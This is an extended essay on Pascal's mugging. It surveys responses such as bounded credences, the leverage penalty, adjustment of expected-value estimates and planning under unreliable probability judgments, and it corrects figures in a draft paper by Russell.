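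A mugger could also divide the promise over time. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers one who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of asking for $20 once. It argues that an agent whose credence falls faster than the reward grows may accept the small deals and refuse the large one, although the totals are the same. It also claims, wrongly, that a credence falling at exactly the same rate avoids this inconsistency. With his first function, Pascal refuses to pay 1 util for 10^18 days. Suppose he is instead offered ten million deals, each costing a ten-millionth of a util and promising 10^11 days. Each is worth about a millionth of a util to him, ten times its price. If he judges them one at a time, he accepts them all and pays 1 util in total for a promise of 10^18 days. Only a credence that ignores the size of the promise treats the two arrangements alike, and that is the credence that led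 him to hand over his wallet. Again, he has to consider the total, which means deciding which promises belong together.

Even then, the condition on *p(x)* protects Pascal only from one promise at a time. An action with infinitely many possible rewards can meet the condition for each reward and still have an infinite expected value, as buying a ticket for the St. Petersburg game does. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed an "anti-mugging axiom", which requires that the probability of an event, given what you know, times its utility never exceed some limit. The commenter later suggested that the product should also approach zero as the utility grows. That would still not be enough, because products of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach zero while their sum grows without limit. To avoid the divergent sums in de Blanc's theorem, the credence has to fall somewhat faster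 than 1/*x*.

### Does the promise count against itself?

The charge of being ad hoc would disappear if the ordinary rules of evidence made Pascal's credence fall. Hiller and Hasan appeal to Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier bet on an ace. If *H* is the hypothesis that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise, then after he asks for the wallet and promises *x* days,

new odds of *H* = old odds × (how many times likelier he is to ask for a wallet if *H* is true) × (how many times likelier he is, having asked, to name *x* if *H* is true).

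The first ratio is below 1 because, as Hiller and Hasan pointed out, such a being would have little need for a wallet. Suppose Pascal didn't allow for this when he set his credence at 10^−16, and that a fraud is a thousand times as likely as such a being to ask for one. His credence then drops to 10^−19, and the offer of 10^18 days is worth a tenth of a util. But raising the offer to 10^20 days makes it worth 10 utils.

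The size of the number may be more useful evidence. A fraud can easily add zeros, and they help him if his victim multiplies the reward by its probability. So the larger the number, the more likely it is that the mugger picked it to win the argument. Pascal could reasonably end up thinking the reward less likely than if nobody had mentioned it.

An honest Operator of the Seventh Dimension, though, can add zeros as easily as a fraud can, and he also has to name a number large enough to persuade a sceptic. If honest Operators and frauds would name large numbers about equally often, a large number is not evidence either way.

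Even on assumptions that favour Pascal, this argument alone can't justify refusing the mugger. Suppose every fraud promises exactly a googolplex of days, 10^(10^100), so that hearing this number counts against the mugger as much as possible. If *h* is the chance that an honest Operator would promise a googolplex, Pascal's credence after hearing it is about 10^−16 × *h*. To refuse, he needs *h* to be less than 10^16 divided by a googolplex. He would have to be almost unimaginably sure that honest Operators don't say "a googolplex", and nothing he knows about liars could make him that sure.

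The same limit applies however frauds choose their numbers. Let *h(x)* and *l(x)* be the chances that an honest Operator and a fraud would name *x*. With prior odds of 10^−16 and 1 util to lose, Pascal can refuse every promise only if *x* × *h(x)* is less than about 10^16 × *l(x)* for every *x*. Summed over every *x*, the left side is the average number of days an honest Operator would promise, and the right side is 10^16, because the chances *l(x)* sum to 1. So Pascal can refuse every promise only if he already believes that honest Operators promise fewer than about 10^16 days on average. Suspicion of fraud does lower his credence as the promise grows, but his credence falls as fast as 1/*x* only if he also already believes that honest Operators very rarely make vast promises.

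### Choosing the prior for its result

*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, another LessWrong post, argues that someone who steps outside our simulation presumably has finite resources there, so the more he claims he can do, the less likely he is to be able to do it. When a commenter asked whether the probability falls fast enough, the post's author doubted there was a proof, but thought it reasonable that someone who claims he can do ten times as much is at least ten times less likely to be telling the truth.

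Believing a larger promise less is a good rule for money. An offer to turn $10 into $20 is more believable than an offer to turn it into $200, because we know roughly how much money people have and how hard it is to make. We know nothing comparable about whoever might be running a simulation. For all Pascal can tell, multiplying his happy days by a trillion takes one small change to a program.

Pascal could start with a credence that falls like 1/*x* as the promised reward *x* grows. Critics call this response dogmatic. It makes him extremely confident that certain claims are false, apparently only because he dislikes what would follow from taking them seriously. He would be deciding what to do and then adjusting his beliefs about the world to suit, which reverses the usual order.

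His defenders answer that every prior rests on some starting assumption. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every possible sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the chance of heads on the last toss is still 50%, and you have learned nothing from the first 99. To learn from experience, you must already think regular sequences more likely than irregular ones. Justifying this preference by experience would be circular. They argue that if we accept Occam's razor because we couldn't learn without it, we can accept Pascal's prior because we couldn't make sensible choices without it.

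The analogy with Occam's razor supports the rule less than it seems to. Usefulness does not single out one prior, since credences that fall like 1/*x*, 1/*x*^2 or 1/2^*x*, where *x* is the size of the promise, would all stop a mugger who makes a single promise. Yet these priors assign very different probabilities to a promise of a million days. Adopting the rule also means overriding Occam's razor in exactly the cases under dispute, because a complexity prior barely penalizes the step from 10^100 to a googolplex, while a credence proportional to 1/*x* falls by the full ratio between the two numbers.

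Some defenders say instead that a credence only describes how someone is disposed to choose. On that view, people may pick a prior because of the choices it produces. But then Pascal's low credence only describes his disposition to refuse, so he can't also give it as his reason for refusing.

Pascal need not be as stubborn as the word "dogmatic" suggests. Suppose he thinks that the chance of the mugger's powers reaching *x* days is proportional to 1/*x*, and that the mugger will keep any promise he can. If the mugger then delivers 1,000 extra happy days, the chance that he can deliver a million more rises to about one in 1,000, and Pascal should be willing to trade up to 1,000 days for that promise. He can learn from experience that the mugger's powers are very great, but never that they are unlimited, because he gave that claim a credence of zero. No finite number of kept promises could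 have proved it anyway.

The prior also doesn't help when Pascal knows the odds. Suppose a fair lottery has 10^16 tickets and a prize of 10^18 happy days, and the person running it has convinced Pascal that the prize is real. He must give up one happy day for a ticket. He can't doubt the prize just because it is large, and he should still buy a ticket according to expected utility theory. If buying one seems as absurd as handing over the wallet, then doubt about the mugger's honesty doesn't fully explain why handing over the wallet seems absurd.

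A prior that falls like 1/*x* would be much easier to defend against the mugger if there were a reason for it other than winning the argument. One possible reason is that the larger *x* is, the more rarely anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of *x* other people.

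## Should we doubt that we could affect so many people?

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for such doubt in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Suppose the mugger really has *N* people in his power and lets one person decide what happens to them. Then almost everyone in that world is one of the *N* rather than the person who decides. So before you look at any evidence about who you are, you should think it very unlikely that you are the person who decides, and less likely the larger *N* is. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and tried to work out its consequences.

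### Counting the deciders

Yudkowsky's version of the argument starts from a limit on how many people can decide one person's fate. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for a decision, and that at most ten such decisions can settle what becomes of any one person. Each person's fate is then in the hands of at most 10 × 10 = 100 deciders. A world of *M* people contains at most 100*M* pairs of a decider and someone whose fate he decides. Anyone who decides for *N* people accounts for *N* of those pairs, so at most 100*M*/*N* people can be in that position. If you are equally likely to be anyone, your chance of being one of them is at most

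(100*M*/*N*)/*M* = 100/*N*.

The tens are arbitrary, and other limits would only change the 100.

Unlike a prior that simply falls like 1/*x*, this argument leaves you free to believe that the world is enormous. The mugger is making two claims, that a being with *N* people in his power will let someone decide their fate, and that the someone is you. The penalty applies only to the claim about you. If *q* is your credence that such a being exists, your credence in the whole story is at most 100*q*/*N*, and the expected number of lives you save by paying is at most

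*N* × 100*q*/*N* = 100*q*.

The number of people has dropped out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it.

### Why complexity comes in as well

A constant expected value protects you from the mugger only if the constant is small. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the promise of 3^^^3 lives a credence of exactly 1/3^^^3. Paying five dollars then saves one life on average, which is a bargain. But the buyer asks whether the mugger would save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and the mugger agrees. The smaller promise is 500 times as credible, so the buyer still saves one life on average and pays only a penny.

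The leverage penalty by itself doesn't make expected utilities converge either, because promises of 3^^^3 lives, 3^^^3 + 1 lives and so on would each add one expected life to the total.

Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity prior and adds the leverage penalty. A hypothesis that takes *K* bits to describe and in which you decide the fate of *N* people gets a prior of roughly (2^−*K*)/*N*. In the earlier example, the story took 400 bits with 10^100 lives and 420 bits with a googolplex. Leaving out the factor of 100, the expected number of lives saved is now about 10^−120 for the smaller promise and 10^−126 for the larger one. The larger promise is worth less because it takes more bits to describe. The total over all possible muggers is finite because the terms 2^−*K* add up to no more than 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior, because 1/*N* can fall faster than any computable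 function of program length.

Complexity and leverage seem unrelated, so Yudkowsky asked whether any single reality could make both penalties correct. He described one based on the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Each universe gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" that halves with every extra bit in its program, and this fluid is then divided among all the universe's parts. He chose the silly name to show how confused he was about the subject. Some commenters objected that a theory of choice shouldn't determine what exists. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't claiming that the fluid exists, only that the two penalties are consistent, since a world could satisfy both.

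### The man who cannot be convinced

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. His target replies that the chance of being able to do so much good is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes with galaxies in their folds, and the sky tears open to show him at a keyboard beside a green button that will save everyone. The target still refuses, because he thinks even this isn't enough evidence to overcome such a low probability.

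By his own standards, he is right. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, he needs a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of seeing the same thing if the story is false, and his neurons could misfire in a way that fakes the scene. That chance is tiny but far greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky also calculated a limit on the likelihood ratio anyone could get from a century of observing the world, at a megabit a second with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. He gave it as 10^(10^26) to 1. His assumptions give only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, but both figures are far below a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

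A few days later the same man is at work in a physics institute when a colleague runs in with some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. He notices that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of lives. People alive today could prevent those lives by destroying civilization, so everyone alive today would have enormous leverage over the future. He concludes that the equations must be wrong.

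This part of the story is more troubling, since it involves no magic and no mugger. But it overstates what Hanson's argument requires. The physicist can accept the equations and even that a googolplex of people will live. He only has to deny that he is one of the few whose choices determine whether they do. Perhaps he is one of the descendants, living in a simulation of our century, or perhaps humanity will never use dark energy whatever anyone does now. He would still be certain that the future doesn't depend on him, though, and no evidence could change his mind.

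### Early humans and 10^80 centuries of life

For smaller numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky's example is our own situation. The galaxies we could reach contain something like 10^80 atoms, and he supposes very loosely that a successful civilization could turn them into 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. If they share responsibility for that future, and each life in it depends on up to ten such decisions, the prior of being one of them is about

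10^11 × 10/10^80 = 10^−68.

That is a factor of about 2^226, so 226 bits of evidence will bring it to even odds. Yudkowsky thinks you can get them by looking around the room. If only early humans have experiences like yours, then those experiences occur in only about one century of life in 10^69, so having them is very strong evidence that you are an early human. He concludes more generally that your experiences must be at least as rare as your leverage is large. He doesn't think the penalty is a reason for modesty, and he warns against accepting a small prior at face value while finding clever reasons to distrust all the evidence against it.

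However, the calculation assumes the vast future will happen. It compares early humans with later people in the same universe and ignores universes in which there are no later people. Suppose you are equally likely to be anyone in your universe. If humanity dies out soon, you were certain to be an early human. If 10^80 centuries of life lie ahead, the chance was about 10^−69. Your room looks the same in both cases, so looking around it can't offset this difference, and you should conclude that the long future almost certainly won't happen. This is the Doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject. Yudkowsky worried at the end of his post that his proposal might have crazy consequences of this sort. Dividing a universe's probability among all its physical parts, as he also suggested, would reduce the problem, because an empty galaxy has about as many parts as an inhabited one.

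Even within a single universe, if it contains a googolplex of people, you are far more likely to be deluded than to control everyone's fate. Suppose that one person in 10^30 hallucinates a scene like the one in the alley. Then 10^(10^100 − 30) people wrongly believe that they control everyone's fate, and at most a handful are right. No experience can be rare enough to show that you are one of the handful.

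### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky then noticed that someone who accepts the penalty may still pay. The mugger promises to save 3^^^3 lives, and the target gives this a credence of 1/3^^^3. The sky opens. The target thinks this was at least a billion times likelier to happen if the mugger is telling the truth, so his credence rises to 10^9/3^^^3. He is as sure as ever that the man is lying, but the expected number of lives saved is now

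3^^^3 × 10^9/3^^^3 = 10^9,

and he hands over the five dollars. If the mugger had promised 3^^^4 lives on the same evidence, the answer would also have been a billion. The target responds in exact proportion to the evidence and ignores the size of the promise, which is how a sensible person ought to behave.

*Pascal's Muggle* calls this reasoning "a bit suspicious", and Yudkowsky was nervous about a man who pays while believing that he is almost certainly achieving nothing. The figure of a billion lives also depends on the dialogue leaving out the complexity prior. On the combined prior, the story that took 420 bits was worth 10^−126 lives before the sky opened, and evidence of a billion to one raises this only to 10^−117. To make the offer worth even one life, the mugger would need evidence of 10^126 to 1, which he can't supply if the chance of hallucinating such a scene is anywhere near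 one in a billion. The complexity prior was necessary to make the sums converge, but it makes the target refuse again, even after he sees a hole in the sky.

### May you change your prior after a shock?

Yudkowsky's own answer was to refuse before the sky opens and pay afterwards, though his reasoning departs from Bayes' theorem. If you gave a claim a prior of 10^−100 and then saw evidence favouring it by 10^10 to 1, Bayes' theorem would raise your credence to 10^−90. Yudkowsky would instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, and whether the prior was a mistake. People with well-calibrated priors hardly ever see evidence of ten billion to one for something false, so a faulty prior is a good explanation when such evidence turns up.

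The mugger replies that if a hole in the sky would persuade you, you must already give his story some credence, because your credence in a claim can't be lower than the chance of seeing the evidence multiplied by the credence you would have after seeing it. That minimum is enormous compared with 1/3^^^3, so he concludes that you should pay now. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is inconsistent and defends it by pointing to the limits of human reasoning. Someone might give a theorem a 50% chance, then hear of a lemma that obviously implies it and give the lemma and theorem together a 90% chance. Those answers are inconsistent, but nobody can see every consequence of their beliefs in advance. Yudkowsky insists that the mugger must produce the evidence, not just ask people to imagine it.

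Alex Mennen, replying on LessWrong in 2017, argued that the comparison fails. The person who hears the lemma learns something he hadn't thought of, whereas Yudkowsky has already thought about the hole in the sky and decided how he would react, so limited computing power can't excuse him from drawing the conclusion now. In Mennen's example, someone thinks there is a 10^−12 chance of seeing the hole, and would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of honesty after seeing it. That person's credence in the story today should be at least 10^−15. Yudkowsky had also argued that some credences must be almost infinitely small because they have to add up to 1. Mennen answered that a complexity prior adds up to 1 without making such simple stories nearly that improbable, and that nobody could consider 10^(10^26) rival hypotheses.

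He also devised a test of whether anyone really holds a credence of 1/3^^^3. After opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he was telling the truth about the lives, then, say, an outsider will win tomorrow's race. Most people would treat this as a tip and might bet a little money on it at good odds. Someone with the leverage prior would ignore it, because it depends on a claim they still consider practically impossible.

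Mennen's argument is hard to answer. Either the hole in the sky would leave you unconvinced, as it left the man in the story, or you already believe the mugger enough for a large promise to outweigh five dollars. The rule for shocks describes how a reasonable person would behave, but it doesn't give credences under which that behaviour maximizes expected utility. Mennen thought that people refuse because there is a limit to how much they value any outcome.

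The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered both of them two days after Mennen's post, also refuses before the sky opens and pays afterwards, but without claiming a tiny credence. He thinks the chance that the mugger is a Matrix Lord is far higher than five in a googolplex. He considers the penalty a "crude hack" that people adopted because they had fixed the utilities and needed something else to adjust. His policy of not rewarding people for naming large numbers, because that attracts liars, leads to the same behaviour. Once the sky has opened, the mugger has plainly spent more than five dollars' worth of effort, so he isn't doing it for the money. Mowshowitz adds that he would probably be dreaming, and that the show alone would be worth five dollars.

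A commenter pointed out that, without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of people would outweigh any concern about attracting liars. Mowshowitz replied that people in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords' own, face similar choices, so his policy has vast stakes on both sides. He also said that merely hearing someone make the claim would raise his credence in it above 1/3^^^^3, and that he accepted the inconsistency. So he needs Yudkowsky's excuse too, and he needs it as soon as he hears the claim.

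### What should a bystander believe?

A penalty that depends only on how many people *you* can affect doesn't apply to a passer-by who hears the whole conversation but has no say in the outcome. She could give the mugger's story a credence of 10^−126 while the target, who has heard the same words, gives it 10^−126 divided by a googolplex. If she then stepped forward to pay the five dollars herself, her credence would have to collapse, even though stepping forward gives her no new evidence about Matrix Lords. This version of the penalty therefore can't be right.

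Hanson's counting gives a better answer. Bystanders to such a decision are almost as rare as deciders. If ten people overhear each decision, a random person's chance of being among them is at most 1,000/*N*, only ten times the chance of being the decider. The passer-by should therefore doubt what she sees about as much as the target does.

One commenter on the post compared the scene to a lottery. Suppose a trillion people each hold one ticket, one of them wins, and pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one person in a million. There are then a million false visits for the one real visit, so the person who answers the door should expect a prankster, and so should a neighbour watching from the window. In this comparison, the penalty assumes that the number of pranks grows with the lottery while the number of winners doesn't. If the number of pranks stayed the same, a bigger lottery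 would give no more reason to doubt the man at the door.

### Can the mugger get around it?

Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tried to invent a world in which vast leverage is common. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human history one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars, and for every payment he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so that much influence isn't rare.

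The example works only if each person can suffer almost without limit. If one person in a billion controls a googolplex of specks, then each person must receive, on average, a googolplex divided by a billion specks. No one could receive that many in a human lifetime. If we cap the number of specks per person, the original count applies again, with the cap in place of 100. In a long chain of events, early people influence everyone who comes later, but very few of them can be mainly responsible for what happens to a vast number of others.

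In Mennen's hypothetical world, there are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a Matrix Lord in disguise approaches one of them. If that copy refuses to pay, he kills all the rest, who never see or imagine anything like the mugging. Mennen assumes an updateless decision theory, under which you choose the policy that looks best before you consider your own evidence. All the copies share one policy, so it doesn't matter which copy you happen to be. If that policy is to refuse, practically all of them die, and the hypothesis that you are in such a world is much more probable than 1 in 3^^^3.

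*more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen's follow-up, reports readers' objection to this, which is that you should also consider a world with 3^^^3 copies and no Matrix Lord, where ordinary frauds approach some of them. That world is much more probable, and a policy of paying costs five dollars for every copy a fraud approaches. If frauds approach one copy in a million and you value a life at five million dollars, paying loses the equivalent of a trillionth of a life per copy in the world of frauds, while refusing loses about one life per copy in the world with the Matrix Lord. You should therefore refuse if the Matrix Lord's world is less than a trillionth as probable as the other, which it surely is. The number 3^^^3 cancels, so the choice again doesn't depend on the size of the promise, this time without any penalty on the prior. The answer may change if the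 sky has opened, because very few frauds can do that.

### When the reward goes to Pascal

Doubting that one could affect so many people doesn't help Pascal in Bostrom's dialogue, because only his own fate is at stake. The promise of 10^18 happy days still has an expected value of 100 utils.

One could count days of life instead, much as Yudkowsky counted centuries. Suppose Pascal reasons as if today were picked at random from all the days of his life. If the mugger is lying, Pascal will live for about 25,000 days, and today had a 1 in 25,000 chance of being picked. If the mugger is honest, the chance was about 1 in 10^18. Multiplying by the ratio of these chances, 2.5 × 10^−14, lowers Pascal's credence that the mugger is honest from 10^−16 to 2.5 × 10^−30, and the value of the deal to 2.5 trillionths of a util. A promise of a googolplex of days would be worth the same, so he keeps his wallet.

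This is harder to accept than Hanson's original argument. There, the mugger could have approached any of a vast number of people, so the target has reason to ask why he was chosen. But nobody picked today out of Pascal's life, and a very long life has to include its early days just as a short one does. The same reasoning would also make anyone doubt a medicine in proportion to how much it was supposed to extend life, though for 10^18 days about 46 bits of good evidence would overcome the doubt.

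Instead of more days, the mugger could offer a single moment of pleasure as good as 10^18 happy days. This adds no people and no extra time. Unless a stronger pleasure needs a proportionally larger mind to feel it, the leverage penalty doesn't apply, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

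## Does our unreliability about tiny probabilities justify refusing?

Nobody can reliably tell a credence of 10^−16 from one of 10^−19, yet Pascal's choice depends on the difference. In Bostrom's example, the mugger's offer has an expected value of 100 utils at 10^−16, but at 10^−19 the expected value is a tenth of a util, which is less than the wallet is worth. Perhaps Pascal should refuse because he can't trust his own estimate.

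But doubt about a credence is not by itself a reason to lower it. If Pascal thinks that 10^−16 and 10^−19 are equally likely to be right, he should use their average, about 5 × 10^−17, and the offer is still worth 50 utils. Many people find this unsatisfactory. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects that averaging treats a shaky estimate like a well-founded one, when shaky reasoning ought to make people more hesitant to act. To justify refusing, someone has to explain why the doubt should lower the estimate.

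### An estimate as a noisy measurement

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that people shouldn't multiply a few guesses together and treat the result as the expected value. He thought they should treat it as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they already know about how much good such actions usually do. He still accepted the goal of doing as much expected good as possible.

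Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. A beer-rating site he cites gets this result by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

For estimates of value, he assumes that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its standard deviation measures its width, and about two-thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the middle. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *X* with an error of standard deviation *e*, then

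final estimate = (*m*/*s*^2 + *X*/*e*^2) / (1/*s*^2 + 1/*e*^2).

This is an average of *m* and *X* in which the less certain figure gets less weight. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it simplifies to *X*/(1 + *e*^2). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 then gives a final estimate of 5. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 gives about 0.001, so it barely changes the prior mean.

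Karnofsky supposes that the error in a mugger's case is as large as the estimate itself. If the things Pascal could do with 10 livres are worth 0 utils on average, with a standard deviation of 1 util, then an offer estimated at *X* utils has a final value of *X*/(*X*^2 + 1), or just under 1/*X*, so bigger claims count for less. The offer in Bostrom's story, estimated at 100 utils, is worth about 0.01 utils to Pascal after this adjustment, and he keeps his wallet. If the mugger promises 10^20 days instead, the estimate rises to 10,000 utils and the final value falls to 0.0001.

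The adjustment also treats the mugger's offer differently from the fair lottery with 10^16 tickets and a prize of 10^18 happy days. A ticket has the same estimated value as the mugger's offer, 100 utils, but Pascal knows the lottery's odds. If his error is only a tenth of a util, the adjusted estimate is 99 utils and he buys the ticket.

### How fast does the error grow?

If the error did not grow with the estimate, the mugger could still make paying look worthwhile by promising enough. With the error fixed at 1,000, an initial estimate of a billion gives a final estimate of about 1,000, and a larger promise would raise it further.

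Karnofsky defended letting the error grow with the estimate in a follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He argued that when an estimate is rough, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is. On his assumptions that chance is 16%, and the final estimate peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1, then declines. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted in a comment that the error should grow so fast, and suggested *X*/2 or the square root of *X*. With *X*/2, the curve has the same shape but peaks at 1 when *X* is 2. With the square root, the final estimate is *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising but never reaches 1, so Pascal would still refuse to pay 1 util. This example shows that a final estimate can always rise with the initial one without leaving people open to mugging, contrary to what Karnofsky suggested to another commenter.

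A large estimate counts for more when more evidence supports it. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives an adjusted estimate of about 0.1. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with the same error, give 5. A mugger who only repeats his claim hasn't supplied any independent estimates.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 1 util, the prior chance that handing over 10 livres is worth more than 100 utils is about 10^−2174. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), a reply paid for by a charity that works on AI risk, argues that nobody really holds beliefs like this. Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if the disputed claim is true and is otherwise fair. Dozens of heads in a row would convince most people that the claim is true, but with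 this prior Pascal would need more than 7,000.

The first numerical example has a related fault. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 or more should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Someone who gets one should suspect that the prior or the assumed size of the error is wrong, as Yudkowsky pointed out, instead of settling on 5 as a compromise.

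Carl Shulman, commenting on the follow-up, objected that past results already contradicted the normal prior. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, yet under a normal prior the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved. He proposed applying it to the logarithm of the number instead, so that each standard deviation multiplies the number of lives saved rather than adding a fixed amount.

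Taking logarithms helps with vaccines but can make us vulnerable to the mugger again. Suppose the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms (a factor of about 2.7). The final estimate of the logarithm is then half the logarithm of the mugger's figure, *X*. The expected value is higher than this midpoint suggests, because the cases where the truth is larger add more than the cases where it is smaller take away. Kaas points out that the midpoint therefore needs an upward correction, which grows with the remaining uncertainty. Here the expected value is about 1.28 times the square root of *X*, so a promise 100 times larger is worth ten times more. To stop this, the likely error would have to grow with the size of the promise even when measured as a multiple.

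Karnofsky thought the exact curve mattered less than whether the prior chance of doing at least *X* good falls faster than *X* rises. He is right if the estimate's error grows in proportion to the estimate. When that chance falls in proportion to 1/*X*^1.5, a huge and equally uncertain estimate barely changes the expected value. When it falls only in proportion to 1/√*X*, the final estimate grows roughly with √*X*, so the mugger can promise enough to justify any amount he asks for. A complexity prior falls even more slowly at the numbers a short program can compute.

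A simple example from Kaas shows how much depends on this. An invention has a return of 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It is four times as likely to answer 100 when the return really is 100 as when it isn't. If it does answer 100, the expected return is still only about 0.54, most of it from the possibility that the return is 1. If the largest possible return is 10,000 instead of 100, with the same probabilities, and the analysis answers 10,000, the expected return is about 4.5. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a 10,000 return, even though the analysis is no more reliable than before.

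Karnofsky's prior prevents this by setting a limit, before anyone makes a promise, on how much good an action could do. When the mugger raised his offer from 10^18 to 10^20 days, the final value fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 utils, which amounts to lowering Pascal's credence from 10^−20 to 10^−24. The adjustment is therefore another way of believing larger promises less, with credence falling in inverse proportion to the square of the promise, and it needs an independent justification too. Karnofsky appeals to life experience, which is good evidence about restaurants and charities but little evidence about the Operators of the Seventh Dimension.

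Kaas also objects that an estimate may already include the prior. Pascal's 10^−16 was supposed to be his credence after considering everything he knew, including how rarely strangers keep extravagant promises. Adjusting it again would count that knowledge twice. A second adjustment makes sense only if Pascal may have misjudged what his evidence supports.

### Planning for the next mugger

Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) takes up this possibility in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about his bargain with the mugger, which he thinks is wonderful. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people like him and advises him to decide now how he will respond tomorrow. Pascal agrees to bind himself to whatever plan has the highest expected utility today.

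Binding himself makes no difference if he reasons perfectly. A plan assigns a response to each way the next mugger might look. Its expected utility is the sum, over all those appearances, of the probability of the appearance times the value of the response to it. If Pascal updates correctly, his credence tomorrow will be the one he now assigns on the supposition that the mugger looks that way. A deal that will seem worth taking tomorrow therefore already seems worth including in the plan, and the best plan is to accept every such deal. (This ignores any effect of the plan on how many muggers turn up.)

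Arnauld then asks whether Pascal is sure to update correctly in a dark alley. Pascal considers a simple model with two kinds of mugger, equally common. His evidence supports a credence of 10^−16 for one kind and 10^−20 for the other, but he can't tell them apart and might as well toss a coin. Whatever he guesses, the credence he should plan with is the average:

1/2 × 10^−16 + 1/2 × 10^−20 = 5.0005 × 10^−17.

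Suppose the next mugger asks for Pascal's probability estimate and promises enough days to give him a 50% expected return. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. Pascal will then value the offer at 1.5 utils, but judging now, he values it at only 0.75, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days to make the deal look equally good. Judging now, Pascal values that offer at about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to accept. He would therefore pay a mugger who looks shady but refuse one who looks more honest.

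Pascal finds this bizarre, but it follows because he trusts both men equally, his impressions being worthless, and the shady one has promised 10,000 times as many days. He should accept any promise above about 2 × 10^16 days from either man. Someone with a reliable estimate of 10^−16 would accept anything above 10^16 days. Allowing for error has doubled the promise needed from the honest-looking mugger, and Bostrom's offer of 10^18 days is still worth 50 utils.

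Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10^−17. The mugger would then base the offer on that figure, and Pascal should accept every time. Arnauld replies that real people aren't hopeless judges of character. Pascal should adjust his credence somewhat when he sees the man, but he may adjust it too much or too little.

### Mistakes of several powers of ten

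Russell's second model allows for this. It uses log odds, which for tiny probabilities almost equal the exponent in base ten, so a credence of 10^−16 has log odds of about −16. Before meeting the mugger, Pascal expects his evidence to support log odds around −16, with a standard deviation of 2. His own estimate will differ from the log odds his evidence supports by an error with a standard deviation of 3, and is as likely to be too high as too low.

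Arnauld suspects that such errors make Pascal overvalue long shots. Overestimating a probability by a factor of ten adds more to it than underestimating it by the same factor removes. For example, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, well above the middle figure. The August 2022 draft of the paper concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, and so refuse an offer that seems to return his money a hundredfold.

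That figure is wrong. For an estimate of −12, the formula for combining normal distributions gives a mean of

(−16/4 − 12/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) = −14.77,

with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 36/13, or about 2.77. To get the expected probability, one has to add half the variance times the natural logarithm of 10, which is 3.19. The result is 10^−11.58, or about 2.6 × 10^−12. Pascal should therefore *raise* his estimate of 10^−12 by a factor of 2.6 and accept the hundredfold offer. Using 13/36 for the variance instead of 36/13 reproduces the draft's 225, so the fraction was probably upside down. The same slip explains its other two figures:

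| Pascal's estimate | Change in the draft | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | cut about 5,000-fold | cut about 9-fold |
| 10^−12 | cut 225-fold | raised 2.6-fold |
| 10^−20 | raised about 1,500-fold | raised about 900,000-fold |

The upward adjustments come from the same lopsidedness that worried Arnauld. Although Pascal's prior centres on 10^−16, its average is about 10^−11.4, because the few muggers who deserve much more trust pull it up. He should therefore lower estimates above that average and raise those below it. He would refuse a hundredfold return only if his estimate were above about 10^−8.5, as it would be for roughly one mugger in fifty.

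In Bostrom's offer, if Pascal's estimate is 10^−16 and he knows he is this unreliable, he should plan with a credence of about 1.5 × 10^−13. The 10^18 days then have an expected value of about 150,000 utils instead of 100.

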